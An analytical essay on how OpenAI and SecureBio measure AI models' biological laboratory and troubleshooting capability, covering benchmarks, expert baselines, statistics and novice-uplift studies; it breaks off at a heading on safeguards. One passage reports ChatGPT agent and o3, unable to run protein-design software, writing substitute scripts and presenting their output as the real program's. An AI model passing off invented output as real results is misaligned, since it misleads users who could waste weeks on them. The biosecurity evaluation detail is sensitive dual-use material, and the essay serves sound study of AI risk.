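OpenAI put four sets of written questions to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and added a fifth for GPT-5 three weeks later. The questions cover how to do biological laboratory work and how to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI focuses on these skills because it suspects that learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). For the 2025 models, OpenAI plotted most of the scores on charts, and its written results mainly state whether a model came out above or below a human score.

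### Long-form questions about the five stages

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote long-answer questions about each of the five stages of creating a biological threat, along with detailed marking schemes. An automated marker, a version of OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1-preview without its safety measures, scores the answers. OpenAI compared the marker's scores with those of a trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the marking schemes and the marker in response to the expert's comments.

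OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent and o3, with web access, scored above 20% at all five stages. It wrote that the helpful-only version of GPT-5 seemed able to bring together the relevant information at each stage.

OpenAI reported no expert baseline for this test, so readers can't tell whether a biologist would have scored 15% or 90%. The 20% isn't a pass mark either. The result shows that the models had some relevant ability at every stage, but it can't show progress from one model to the next, because a model that scored 25% at each stage and one that scored 95% would both be "above 20%". By July 2026, OpenAI no longer listed this test among those it used for the High threshold.

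### Virology troubleshooting

The virology questions come from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists who had doctorates or were close to finishing them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with a picture, and the model chooses from a list of possible answers. OpenAI used 350 of these questions in 2025 and described them as fully held out, meaning the models had not been trained on them.

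In July 2025, ChatGPT agent had to pick a single answer to each question. It did no better than earlier models. Every model OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, a general chat model from May 2024 that OpenAI did not treat as High. Beating the human average therefore could not help decide whether ChatGPT agent had reached the threshold.

SecureBio then made the test harder, and OpenAI used the new format for GPT-5. The model sees four to ten statements and gets credit only if it selects every true one and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. In this format, 36 virology experts scored 22.1%, which OpenAI called the median in the GPT-5 card but the mean in its 2026 cards.

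The comparison favors the experts because SecureBio gave each of them questions tailored to that person. It notes that experts often don't complete the whole test. A virologist who had to answer every question, including those far from their own work, would probably have scored lower.

Every model in OpenAI's August comparison still outscored the experts. SecureBio also ran the test itself and reported scores to OpenAI of 42.0% for o3 and 41.4% for GPT-5. The gap is about two questions, smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, so the harder format didn't show a clear difference between those two models either.

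SecureBio measured about 58% for GPT-6 Astra a year later, so the test can show that models are improving at virology questions. It doesn't show when models first matched the experts, because o3 had already scored nearly twice as high.

### ProtocolQA Open-Ended

FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, published a multiple-choice test called ProtocolQA. OpenAI took 108 of its questions and removed the answer options, so the model has to write a short answer and can't guess or rule options out. Each question gives a commonly published laboratory procedure with a glaring mistake inserted, and the result of following it. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. A baking version might be a standard bread recipe with the oven set to 60 degrees instead of 220, and a report that the loaf came out pale and wet.

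The 19 scientists who set the human baseline had a median score of 42%, or about 45 questions. OpenAI also gives a higher expert score of 54%, or about 58 questions, which it called the "consensus expert baseline" in the 2025 cards and the 80th percentile expert in 2026.

An 80th percentile score is that of one strong person, roughly the fourth or fifth best in a group of 19. A consensus score is what the group would get if it submitted its most common answer to each question. Consensus is awkward to apply to a test with free-text answers, where two experts may describe the same fix in different words, so the 2026 label of 80th percentile is easier to make sense of. Both cards give the figure as 54%, but they differ on whether it is one strong scientist's score or the combined score of all 19.

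ChatGPT agent, o3 and GPT-5 all scored below both figures. ChatGPT agent with web access scored highest, ahead of the later GPT-5. To keep the agent from finding answers online, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag attempts that looked like cheating, and reviewed every flagged attempt by hand.

OpenAI reported the scientists' experience but not how long they had for each question or whether they could look things up. If they worked from memory, the 42% understates how well they would do with their usual references, which matters when comparing them with a model that can search the web.

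### Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting

The set that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The 80th percentile expert scored 63%, and the expert consensus scored 80%.

OpenAI describes the consensus as "treating the most common expert response to each question as correct". Taken literally, this would guarantee the experts a score of 100%, so OpenAI presumably graded the most common response against the official answers.

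A group's consensus is usually more accurate than its individual members, because their correct answers agree more often than their mistakes do. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. A group of experts can therefore reach a consensus score of 80% even if hardly any of them could score 80% alone.

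All the models in OpenAI's 2025 comparisons scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, so they did better than a strong individual expert but no better than the group. According to ChatGPT agent's system card, web access helped somewhat. In August, OpenAI reported that o3 was still the best model on this test, so GPT-5 had not improved on it.

The individual score seems the more natural measure for the High threshold, because a novice who lacks know-how would normally ask one experienced person, and few novices could consult a panel. By that standard, the models' test scores were already high enough in July 2025. The consensus score is better suited to testing whether a model knows things that experts in the field collectively don't. OpenAI nevertheless uses 80% as its indicative threshold in the 2026 cards.

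OpenAI may have chosen the consensus because it combines the model's answers in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) labels the scores on this test "cons@32", which appears to mean the most common of 32 answers to each question. It labels the scores on the other tests "pass@1", the chance of success in one attempt. If so, OpenAI is comparing one combined answer with another, but a user who asks the model once would get a less reliable answer than the score suggests.

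### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that aren't available online. Scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down procedures they had personally used, with precise steps, equipment and materials. If a scientist had adapted a procedure from a publication, OpenAI required them to change at least several steps significantly.

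The scientists then wrote three questions about each of their own procedures. In every question they introduced a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the work and described the failed result. After independent experts reviewed the questions, the set contained 156 questions on 52 procedures.

Twelve other scientists with doctorates set the baseline. OpenAI uses their 80th percentile score, 36.4% or about 57 correct answers, as the indicative threshold. In a group of twelve, that is close to the third-best score, so recruiting two or three different people could have moved the threshold by several percentage points.

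OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was the strongest model on this test, one percentage point ahead of o3, and showed the comparison with 36.4% only in a chart. One point is fewer than two of the 156 questions, which is too few to establish that GPT-5 was better than o3. A different choice of questions could shift a score of around 48% by about 8 points either way, and probably by more, because the questions come in groups of three and a model that knows a technique well is likely to get all three right.

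Strong experts scored much lower here than on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, at 36% compared with 54%. Unpublished procedures and subtle errors would explain part of the difference, and specialisation may explain some of it too. The questions span four fields, and a protein engineer asked about a virologist's unpublished procedure may do little better than any other trained biologist. A model trained on extensive text from all four fields has an advantage over any one scientist on a mixed test, but it would have less of an advantage over a specialist advising on a single project.

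### How the yardstick changes the verdict

The table shows where o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 stood in the summer of 2025. A dash marks a comparison that OpenAI did not state in writing.

| Test and yardstick | o3 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions: 20% at every stage (not a human score) | Above | Above | Judged capable at every stage |
| Virology, one answer to pick: average human, 40% | Above | Above | – |
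| Virology, all true statements to pick: experts, 22.1% | Above | – | Above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended: median expert, 42% | Below | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended: higher expert score, 54% | Below | Below | Below |
| Tacit knowledge: 80th percentile expert, 63% | Above | Above | Above |
| Tacit knowledge: expert consensus, 80% | Below | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: 80th percentile expert, 36.4% | One point below GPT-5 | – | Highest score |

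Where OpenAI judged all three models against the same baseline, it reached the same verdict for each. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, all three beat a good individual expert but not the experts' consensus. The results were therefore the same for o3, which OpenAI released as below High, as for the two models that it treated as High.

The scores alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI changed its decision between April and July. The company cited small gains that added up, and ChatGPT agent's lead on ProtocolQA Open-Ended was one of them. But the agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions, and GPT-5 scored below o3 on tacit knowledge. Both models were close enough to o3 that OpenAI's decision depended more on how much risk it would accept near the threshold than on a clear jump in these scores.

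### The scores in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI had settled on four tests for the High threshold, each with one indicative threshold. The virology threshold is 31%, which OpenAI rounded up from the 78th percentile expert's score of 30.8% to estimate the 80th percentile. The thresholds for the other three tests are 54%, 80% and 36.4%.

The next table gives scores for models released between spring and September. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra life-sciences training, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 run with about ten times as much computing per answer. Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and Terra is a cheaper member of it. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure in brackets is the score when OpenAI counts refusals as successes.

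| Test (threshold) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (31%) | 53.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% | 55.5% (Sol) | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (54%) | 37.3% | 36.7% | 36.4% | 43.5% (Sol) | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge (80%) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as successes) | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| TroubleshootingBench (36.4%) | 44.1% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 48.0% (Sol) | 48.4% (63.5%) |

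Every model in the table beat the threshold on virology and on TroubleshootingBench, but none reached it on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. On the tacit-knowledge test, where the threshold is 48 questions out of 60, GPT-5.5 got 47 right and GPT-5.5 Pro got 49.

OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests, though the model passes the tacit knowledge test only with credit for refusals. With that credit, it would pass all four if OpenAI compared it with individual experts, using the median expert on ProtocolQA Open-Ended and the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge.

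ProtocolQA Open-Ended is the test on which models have improved least against people. Sol has the best recent score for which OpenAI has described no adjustment for refusals. It answered 47 questions correctly (43.5%), two more than the median scientist. GPT-6 Astra was about nine questions short of the threshold, even with credit for refusals. Yet the models beat the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which is odd because OpenAI designed that test to be less familiar, with unpublished procedures and subtler faults. The models score similarly on the two tests, but the experts' scores are very different, which accounts for the different results.

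#### Saturated tests

OpenAI wrote that the tacit-knowledge set may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it, and that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation. It is considering retiring both tests.

This is easy to believe for tacit knowledge. Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, had the highest score in the GPT-5.6 family, and GPT-5.4 had already reached 83.8% with credit for refusals. The test has only 60 questions, so the difference between 80% and 84% is about two answers.

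Saturation is a less plausible explanation for Sol's 48% on TroubleshootingBench, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had scored 53.3% a month earlier. Refusals may partly explain Sol's lower score. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 does not refuse sophisticated biology questions, and OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra with about 23 questions that it had refused. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also had extra training in the life sciences, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

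Some questions may also have more than one reasonable answer. A scientist who plants a fault in their own procedure knows what it is, but someone reading about the failed result might suggest a different cause that would produce the same failure. If the marker accepts only the planted fault, both models and experts will lose points for sensible answers. This would limit the models' scores and help explain why strong experts scored only 36%. OpenAI could check by having other specialists judge the answers marked wrong.

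#### Differences between reports on the same model

Scores for the same model vary between cards by more than the gap between neighbouring models. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 44.1% on TroubleshootingBench. A month later, OpenAI wrote that Sol's 48.0% was lower than GPT-5.5's score, so GPT-5.5 must have scored above 48.0% in that comparison. The two GPT-5.5 scores therefore differ by at least six questions. The cause may be a different reasoning effort setting, since the GPT-5.6 card shows results at several levels.

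The tests also change. OpenAI used 350 virology questions for GPT-5.6 in July and 322 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Removing 28 questions could have shifted the result by several points in either direction, depending on whether they were hard or easy, so Sol's 55.5% and GPT-6 Astra's 55.8% may not be directly comparable.

Both problems matter little when a model scores 20 points above a threshold, but they matter a great deal for the tacit-knowledge test and for OpenAI's argument from small gains, where the evidence is a difference of a few questions.

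OpenAI has kept using the four tests. Its addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, published on 30 October 2026, covers all of them, including the two OpenAI had considered retiring. OpenAI calls the tacit-knowledge set "biorisk knowledge" there. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published by OpenAI on 17 November 2026, also has a separate group of tests for the High level. In its own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found mixed changes rather than a distinct increase in biological ability.

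### Whether written answers say anything about bench skill

A common objection to all five tests is that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. The definition of High concerns what novices can create, but OpenAI's question tests include no novices and no laboratory work.

The objection is strongest when applied to the problem descriptions in TroubleshootingBench. A scientist who knows the fault writes each one, so it is accurate, uses the right terms and contains the details the answer depends on. A novice has to produce that description alone. A beginner whose bread fails may report only that it is heavy and not mention that the dough tore when stretched, because they didn't know the tearing mattered. The model can give excellent advice based on that report and still miss the cause.

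Each question also contains exactly one planted mistake, but a beginner may make several at once. Some will be mistakes of touch or timing that the beginner can't see and so won't mention when asking for help.

The experts' low scores also support the objection. The scientists who took ProtocolQA Open-Ended had all worked in laboratories, yet the median scientist got more than half of the questions wrong. Presumably they still get experiments to work. They can look at the material, run a small trial, compare it with a sample they know is good, or ask a colleague. A written test measures none of this. If a competent scientist can score 42%, a model's score of 43% doesn't show that the model is as useful as that scientist in a laboratory.

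A wrong answer also matters more in a laboratory than in a test. On TroubleshootingBench, Sol gave wrong answers or refused on about half the questions, and a novice often couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad. The novice can try again if each attempted fix takes an afternoon, but if each takes weeks, a few plausible wrong answers could end the project. The biosecurity specialists who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI reported that an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical laboratory skills and judgement.

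The scores still have some value despite this objection, because people can put some tacit knowledge into words. A supervisor can tell a student, for example, that a step fails if they rush it. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions target this kind of information, and a model that has it can pass it on in the same way. Many of the virology questions also include images, so they cover some of what a supervisor would notice by looking.

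One-shot tests also leave out the back-and-forth of a conversation. A novice can reply that a fix didn't work, and the model can ask what the material looked like or suggest a check to tell two causes apart. A model that fails a question at the first attempt might solve the same problem after a few exchanges. The tests could therefore understate the help a persistent novice would get, while their ready-made descriptions could overstate it, and the scores don't show which effect is larger.

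OpenAI relies on similar evidence when it describes the benefits of its models. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card reports results on Labwork Bench, a set of questions that require the model to link changes in real laboratory procedures to their experimental results. OpenAI presents it as a test of how well the model can help scientists with real laboratory work. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. If such scores are a reason to expect the model to help scientists, they are also some reason to expect it to help other people with laboratory experience.

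The scores are better evidence that a model would help a graduate with several terms in a teaching laboratory than a student who has passed one course, though OpenAI might count both as novices. The student may struggle to carry out the steps at all, whereas the graduate is likely to get stuck when something fails for no obvious reason, a problem that good troubleshooting advice would solve.

OpenAI's models have consistently scored below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, yet OpenAI has treated them as High. That is defensible given how differently the experts performed on the two troubleshooting tests, but it means that a low score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended has not been enough to rule out High capability, even though low scores should be stronger evidence than high ones.

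OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that further laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change" its decision to treat GPT-6 Astra as High.

Some newer tests come closer to real experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads a hypothesis and some background, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The right answer comes from an actual experiment, so it doesn't depend on an examiner's view of what went wrong. But with 21 results, each one is worth nearly five percentage points of the score.

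The same card includes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can complete without a person. The model worked with three harmless organisms and had to design a way of checking its first results. The test covers planning and sequences of decisions, which short questions leave out. But both tests measure what the model can do by itself. The simulated workflow is less relevant to how much the model would help a novice at a real bench than to the Critical threshold, which covers a model that completes the whole production cycle without people.

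## What outside biologists found when they probed the models

A biologist who spends several hours with a model can press for detail when an answer is vague, rephrase a request, and judge whether the advice would work in a laboratory, none of which is possible with a fixed set of questions. OpenAI arranged for outsiders to probe ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in this way. SecureBio assessed both models, and a separate group of seven specialists spent time with ChatGPT agent.

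SecureBio also used its own written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which supplies the virology questions OpenAI uses in its own testing. SecureBio built two more in the same format. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. A fourth test, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes its own answers, and a marker checks each one against a list of points it must include and points it must leave out. According to Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio keeps the last three tests private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

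### ChatGPT agent compared with o3

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent in July 2025. They used a small set of questions because they had to type each one into the chat window. The "hard" questions were ones that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and the "control" questions were ones that o3 and other leading models always got right. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly. An agent better than o3 should solve some of the hard questions, and a worse one should miss some of the controls.

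On virology, the agent got all 10 control questions right and all 15 hard ones wrong, much as o3 did. A model with a 20% chance of answering each hard question correctly would miss all 15 only about 3.5% of the time, so any improvement on this kind of question was probably small. The human pathogen and molecular biology tests had only five hard and five control questions each, and the agent's abrupt switch to quick answers made both results unreliable.

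The only clear difference was on World-Class Biology, where the agent answered four of ten selected questions correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would have had about a 5% chance of getting four or more right.

This calculation treats the ten questions as equally hard. If some were harder than others and the average chance of a correct answer stayed at 15%, four correct answers would be even less likely. For example, a model that always solved one question, solved a second one half the time and never solved the rest would also average 1.5 correct answers, but it could never get four.

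A bigger problem for the comparison is that SecureBio picked questions that o3 usually failed. Because a model fails some questions partly through bad luck, o3 would probably have done somewhat better on fresh runs. If o3's true success rate was 20%, an equally good model would get four or more right about 12% of the time, or about 22% of the time if the rate was 25%. The bias would be largest if SecureBio used the same ten runs to choose the questions and to score o3.

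SecureBio also chose questions that required a thorough search of the literature, which is what ChatGPT agent does best. Four out of ten is weak evidence about its ability on biology questions in general, but better evidence for SecureBio's narrower conclusion, reported in OpenAI's system card, that the agent was at roughly o3's level on most tasks and better on those that require finding and combining many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

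Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience on dangerous human viruses, also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found that it gave more accurate references and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. It could also answer a request with several parts, covering background, experimental design, procedure and practical advice, in one exchange. This may matter more to a novice than a few extra points on the model's test score. A novice, unlike an expert, may not know what to ask next, and a model that supplies the whole sequence partly makes up for that.

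The agent did less well when it had to operate specialised software. It failed to install or run a protein-design program that SecureBio asked it to use, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. A specialist might notice that the results looked wrong, but a novice could spend weeks working from them. On a more routine task, designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique, the agent scored perfectly in nearly every run.

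### Seven specialists and their ratings

The seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only agent. Some of the tasks they chose or received tested knowledge, such as retrieving or troubleshooting a procedure, and others required the agent to use software and websites. In a survey afterwards, the specialists scored the agent's performance, estimated how much it would help people with different levels of skill, and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

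The seven raters scored the agent's success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. On the knowledge tasks they rated it about as highly as a specialist in the subject. It did worse on tasks that required tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. The average doesn't mean the agent succeeded 77% of the time, because people differ in what they mean by an 8. With so few raters, one person giving a 5 instead of a 9 would lower the average by more than half a point.

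The specialists expected the agent to be most useful to graduate students and to researchers who had laboratory experience and judgement but were moving into a new field. They thought it might reduce days of research to minutes. They were more doubtful that it would help undergraduates, who would still lack practical skills and critical judgement. The agent also made mistakes that could set back a moderately experienced person by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The specialists thought the main danger would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

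Whether these findings suggest that the High threshold was met depends on who counts as a novice. The specialists described graduate students getting substantial help, but they indicated that someone who had taken only one introductory course would probably still fail.

The mistakes are just as hard to interpret. If a project depends on eight details and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all eight right only about 43% of the time. A graduate student will often spot a wrong detail that an undergraduate would miss, so an error rate that matters little to an experienced user could cancel most of the benefit for a novice.

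But the definition has no time limit, so a persistent novice who loses four months and then succeeds still counts. That person would have made mistakes with 2021 tools too. The open question is whether novices make fewer serious mistakes with the agent than without it, which the specialists could only estimate.

Specialists' ratings are good evidence of whether a procedure is correct, whether the model has left out a step, and how serious a given error would be, because only someone who knows the work can judge these things. Specialists can also discover abilities that nobody thought to test for. Their report that an answer was accurate and detailed is better evidence of its quality than a score from an automated marker.

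The specialists are worse placed to judge how a novice would fare. A specialist asks precise questions, uses the right terms, and ignores bad suggestions almost without noticing. Specialists therefore get more out of the model than a novice would, and may overestimate the novice's chances. The opposite error is also possible, since a specialist who took years to learn a technique may believe that nobody could learn it faster. The specialists had no group of novices to observe, with or without the model. OpenAI also published no matching rating for a search engine or for o3, so the agent's 7.7 could mean a large gain over those tools or a small one.

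### GPT-5 and the two versions of each model

For GPT-5, SecureBio no longer had to type in questions by hand. It ran each test ten times on the released model and on a helpful-only version. The table gives the average scores OpenAI published in August 2025, with o3 for comparison. A dash means OpenAI gave no figure.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3 | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
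| Virology | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | – | 22.6% |
| Virology, questions without images | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% | – |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% | – |

The released GPT-5 scored close to o3 throughout. Single runs typically differed from the average by 2 or 3 points, so an average over ten runs should be accurate to about a point. By that measure, o3's 4.6-point lead on human pathogens was too large to be chance, and GPT-5's 3.5-point lead on World-Class Biology probably was too. SecureBio concluded that the two models performed similarly.

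Both models scored about 1.5 times as high as the human experts on molecular biology and nearly twice as high on virology. xAI's Grok 4 scored between 45.8% and 51.7% on the text-only virology, human pathogen and molecular biology tests. So by August 2025, it was normal for a leading model to beat the experts on these tests.

On human pathogens, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored almost 11 points below the released version, and the helpful-only o3 about 12 points below its released version. If refusals had been lowering the released models' scores, one would expect the helpful-only models to score higher. SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these written tests, so removing refusals could do little to raise scores, and the extra training to stop refusals may have removed some knowledge. The GPT-5 versions SecureBio tested also had different dates, 26 July for the helpful-only model and 13 July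 for the released one, so other changes could have contributed.

The size of the gap matters for the earlier findings on ChatGPT agent, because SecureBio's staff and the seven specialists all used the helpful-only version. If that version lost as much ability as GPT-5's did on the pathogen questions, both groups used a weaker model than the one OpenAI was about to release. Neither exercise included the released version, so the loss could equally have been zero, as it was for GPT-5 on molecular biology.

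The released GPT-5 refused all of SecureBio's longer tasks, so SecureBio used the helpful-only version for them. That version scored 0.825 out of 1 on a long virology design exercise, against 0.830 for the helpful-only o3. On writing code for a laboratory robot, it scored 0.15, while o3 and experienced people both scored 0.22. SecureBio's biologists also questioned GPT-5 on selected hazardous topics and again found it broadly similar to o3.

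SecureBio's results therefore agree with OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5 was not clearly ahead of o3.

### SecureBio's assessments in 2026

GPT-5's successors score clearly higher than it on SecureBio's tests. The table combines the August 2025 scores with scores from SecureBio's own reports on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's summary gives a virology score and otherwise describes the change from GPT-6 Astra.

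| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 52.0% | About 54% | About 61% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 64.7% | – | Slightly above GPT-6 Astra |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 56.2% | About 60% | Below GPT-6 Astra |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 53.2% | 68% | Below GPT-6 Astra |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol outscored every human expert on all four tests. SecureBio reported Sol's largest gain over GPT-5.5, about nine points, on World-Class Biology. That implies GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, but SecureBio had measured 53.2% on an early version in April. Early versions and test settings can evidently shift a score by several points, so only the larger gaps in the table should carry much weight.

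An expert's score on these tests can also depend on very few answers. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on World-Class Biology except one, who had answered two questions, both in their own field.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the original virology test as on an updated version that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the updated test as having 279 questions, 172 of which need images. If Astra had relied on clues in the wording of the original questions, its score should have dropped on the new ones. The similar scores make it more likely that the high virology results reflect real knowledge.

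SecureBio's researchers have been less sure how much further such tests can go. One of them said in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that models had surpassed experts on many biology tests and that many of these tests were "pretty much saturated". Scores on SecureBio's four tests could still rise, as the gains in virology show. In June 2026, when it opened a public dashboard of its scores, SecureBio reported that models had surpassed the human experts and were still improving.

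The biologists who questioned the newer models formed a similar impression. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours with early versions of GPT-5.5. When they gave it a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. They considered its plans comparable to ambitious postdoctoral projects.

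SecureBio's specialists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but that a person still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective. In July 2025, the seven specialists had thought an undergraduate would lack that judgement. If the user has to supply it, an increase in the model's knowledge will help a trained person more than an untrained one, and better scores on these tests may overstate the gain for novices. SecureBio did not test this, because none of its assessments included novices.

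Other specialists have tested whether the models help create new threats, which concern the Critical threshold, rather than known ones. Signature Science tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI and found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources. Turner reported that two pandemic scientists who probed GPT-6.2 Astra found it weak at devising new threats.

Mueller, who leads SecureBio, and Donoughe, who leads its AI team, wrote in February 2026 that it "remains an open question" how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk. They made answering it one of SecureBio's priorities for the year. A rise from 41% to 61% on virology shows that models' knowledge has improved, but nobody can yet calculate how many more novices would succeed as a result.

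SecureBio also licenses its tests to several of the companies whose models it assesses, and has supplied them with material for making their models safer. For some assessments, it asks the developer to cover the costs. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to disclosing any funding, refusing money that depends on the results, and choosing its own methods. These rules protect its conclusions better than its access, which the developer controls. SecureBio had the early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it received access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

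## Experiments that gave novices an AI model

The specialists who rated ChatGPT agent could only estimate how much it would help a novice. Experiments can measure this directly by comparing novices with and without a model. OpenAI ran one on GPT-4 and another before releasing ChatGPT agent. Other researchers have since tested novices in real laboratories.

### The ChatGPT agent quizzes

OpenAI ran its 2025 experiment in two waves. Experienced testers with no background in biosafety first tried out the method. A vendor then recruited contractors trained in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology.

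Participants had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a known biological agent, with partial credit for specific and complete answers. Participants could use search engines for both quizzes, but they could use a language model (ChatGPT agent) for only one.

| Quiz topic | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
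|---|---|---|---|
| First topic | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Second topic | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI judged the gains by an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). If d is 0.6 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the model does better than about 73% of the people without it.

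OpenAI didn't publish the values of d, but they can be estimated from the table. The ± figure is about twice the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. On the first topic, this gives a standard deviation of about 13 points without ChatGPT agent and 27 with it, or 22 for the two groups combined, so the gain of 5.8 points is a d of about 0.26. On the second topic, the combined standard deviation is about 26 points and d is about −0.03.

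Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals for d of about −0.17 to 0.68 on the first topic and about −0.48 to 0.41 on the second.

#### What the p-values show

OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of d = 0.6, which it called large. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist the measure is named after, suggested 0.5 for a medium effect and 0.8 for a large one. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. With groups of 38 and 48 people, an ordinary test for any gain would detect a true d of 0.6 nearly nine times in ten, but a true d of 0.26 only about one time in three.

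OpenAI tested whether d was greater than 0.6, not whether there was any gain, and reported p = 0.95 for the first topic and p = 0.99 for the second. If ChatGPT agent's true d were exactly 0.6, about 95% of such experiments would have shown a larger gain than the one observed on the first topic, and about 99% a larger gain than the one on the second. That is fairly good evidence that the true effect was below 0.6 on the first topic, and stronger evidence on the second.

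OpenAI called both results non-significant, which would mean little without the p-values. On the first topic, the observed d would have had to be about 0.97, or some 21 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level in OpenAI's test. An increase in the average score from 45% to 64% with ChatGPT agent would still have been non-significant.

OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent "did not have a large effect" on people's answers. The figures support this but don't rule out a moderate effect. At the top of the interval for the first topic, the gain would be about 15 points, enough to raise a score from 45% to 60%.

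#### The order of the quizzes

Judging by the group sizes, the 38 people who did the first topic without ChatGPT agent probably did the second with it, except for five who dropped out. The other 48 probably did the first topic with it and the second without. If so, the average of the two differences is a better estimate than either one alone.

If the group of 48 were 5 points better at quizzes, ChatGPT agent's apparent gain would be 5 points higher on the first topic and 5 points lower on the second, so the average would stay the same. The average gain is about 2.5 points, plus or minus about 7.

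Averaging can't remove the effect of quiz order. OpenAI described the quiz without a language model as the first and the one with ChatGPT agent as the second. After an hour on the first quiz, participants would have a better idea of what kind of answers the second required, which would make ChatGPT agent look more helpful than it was. If they were tired, it would look less helpful. OpenAI could have separated these effects from the model's help by having half the participants use ChatGPT agent first.

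#### A test of the safeguards

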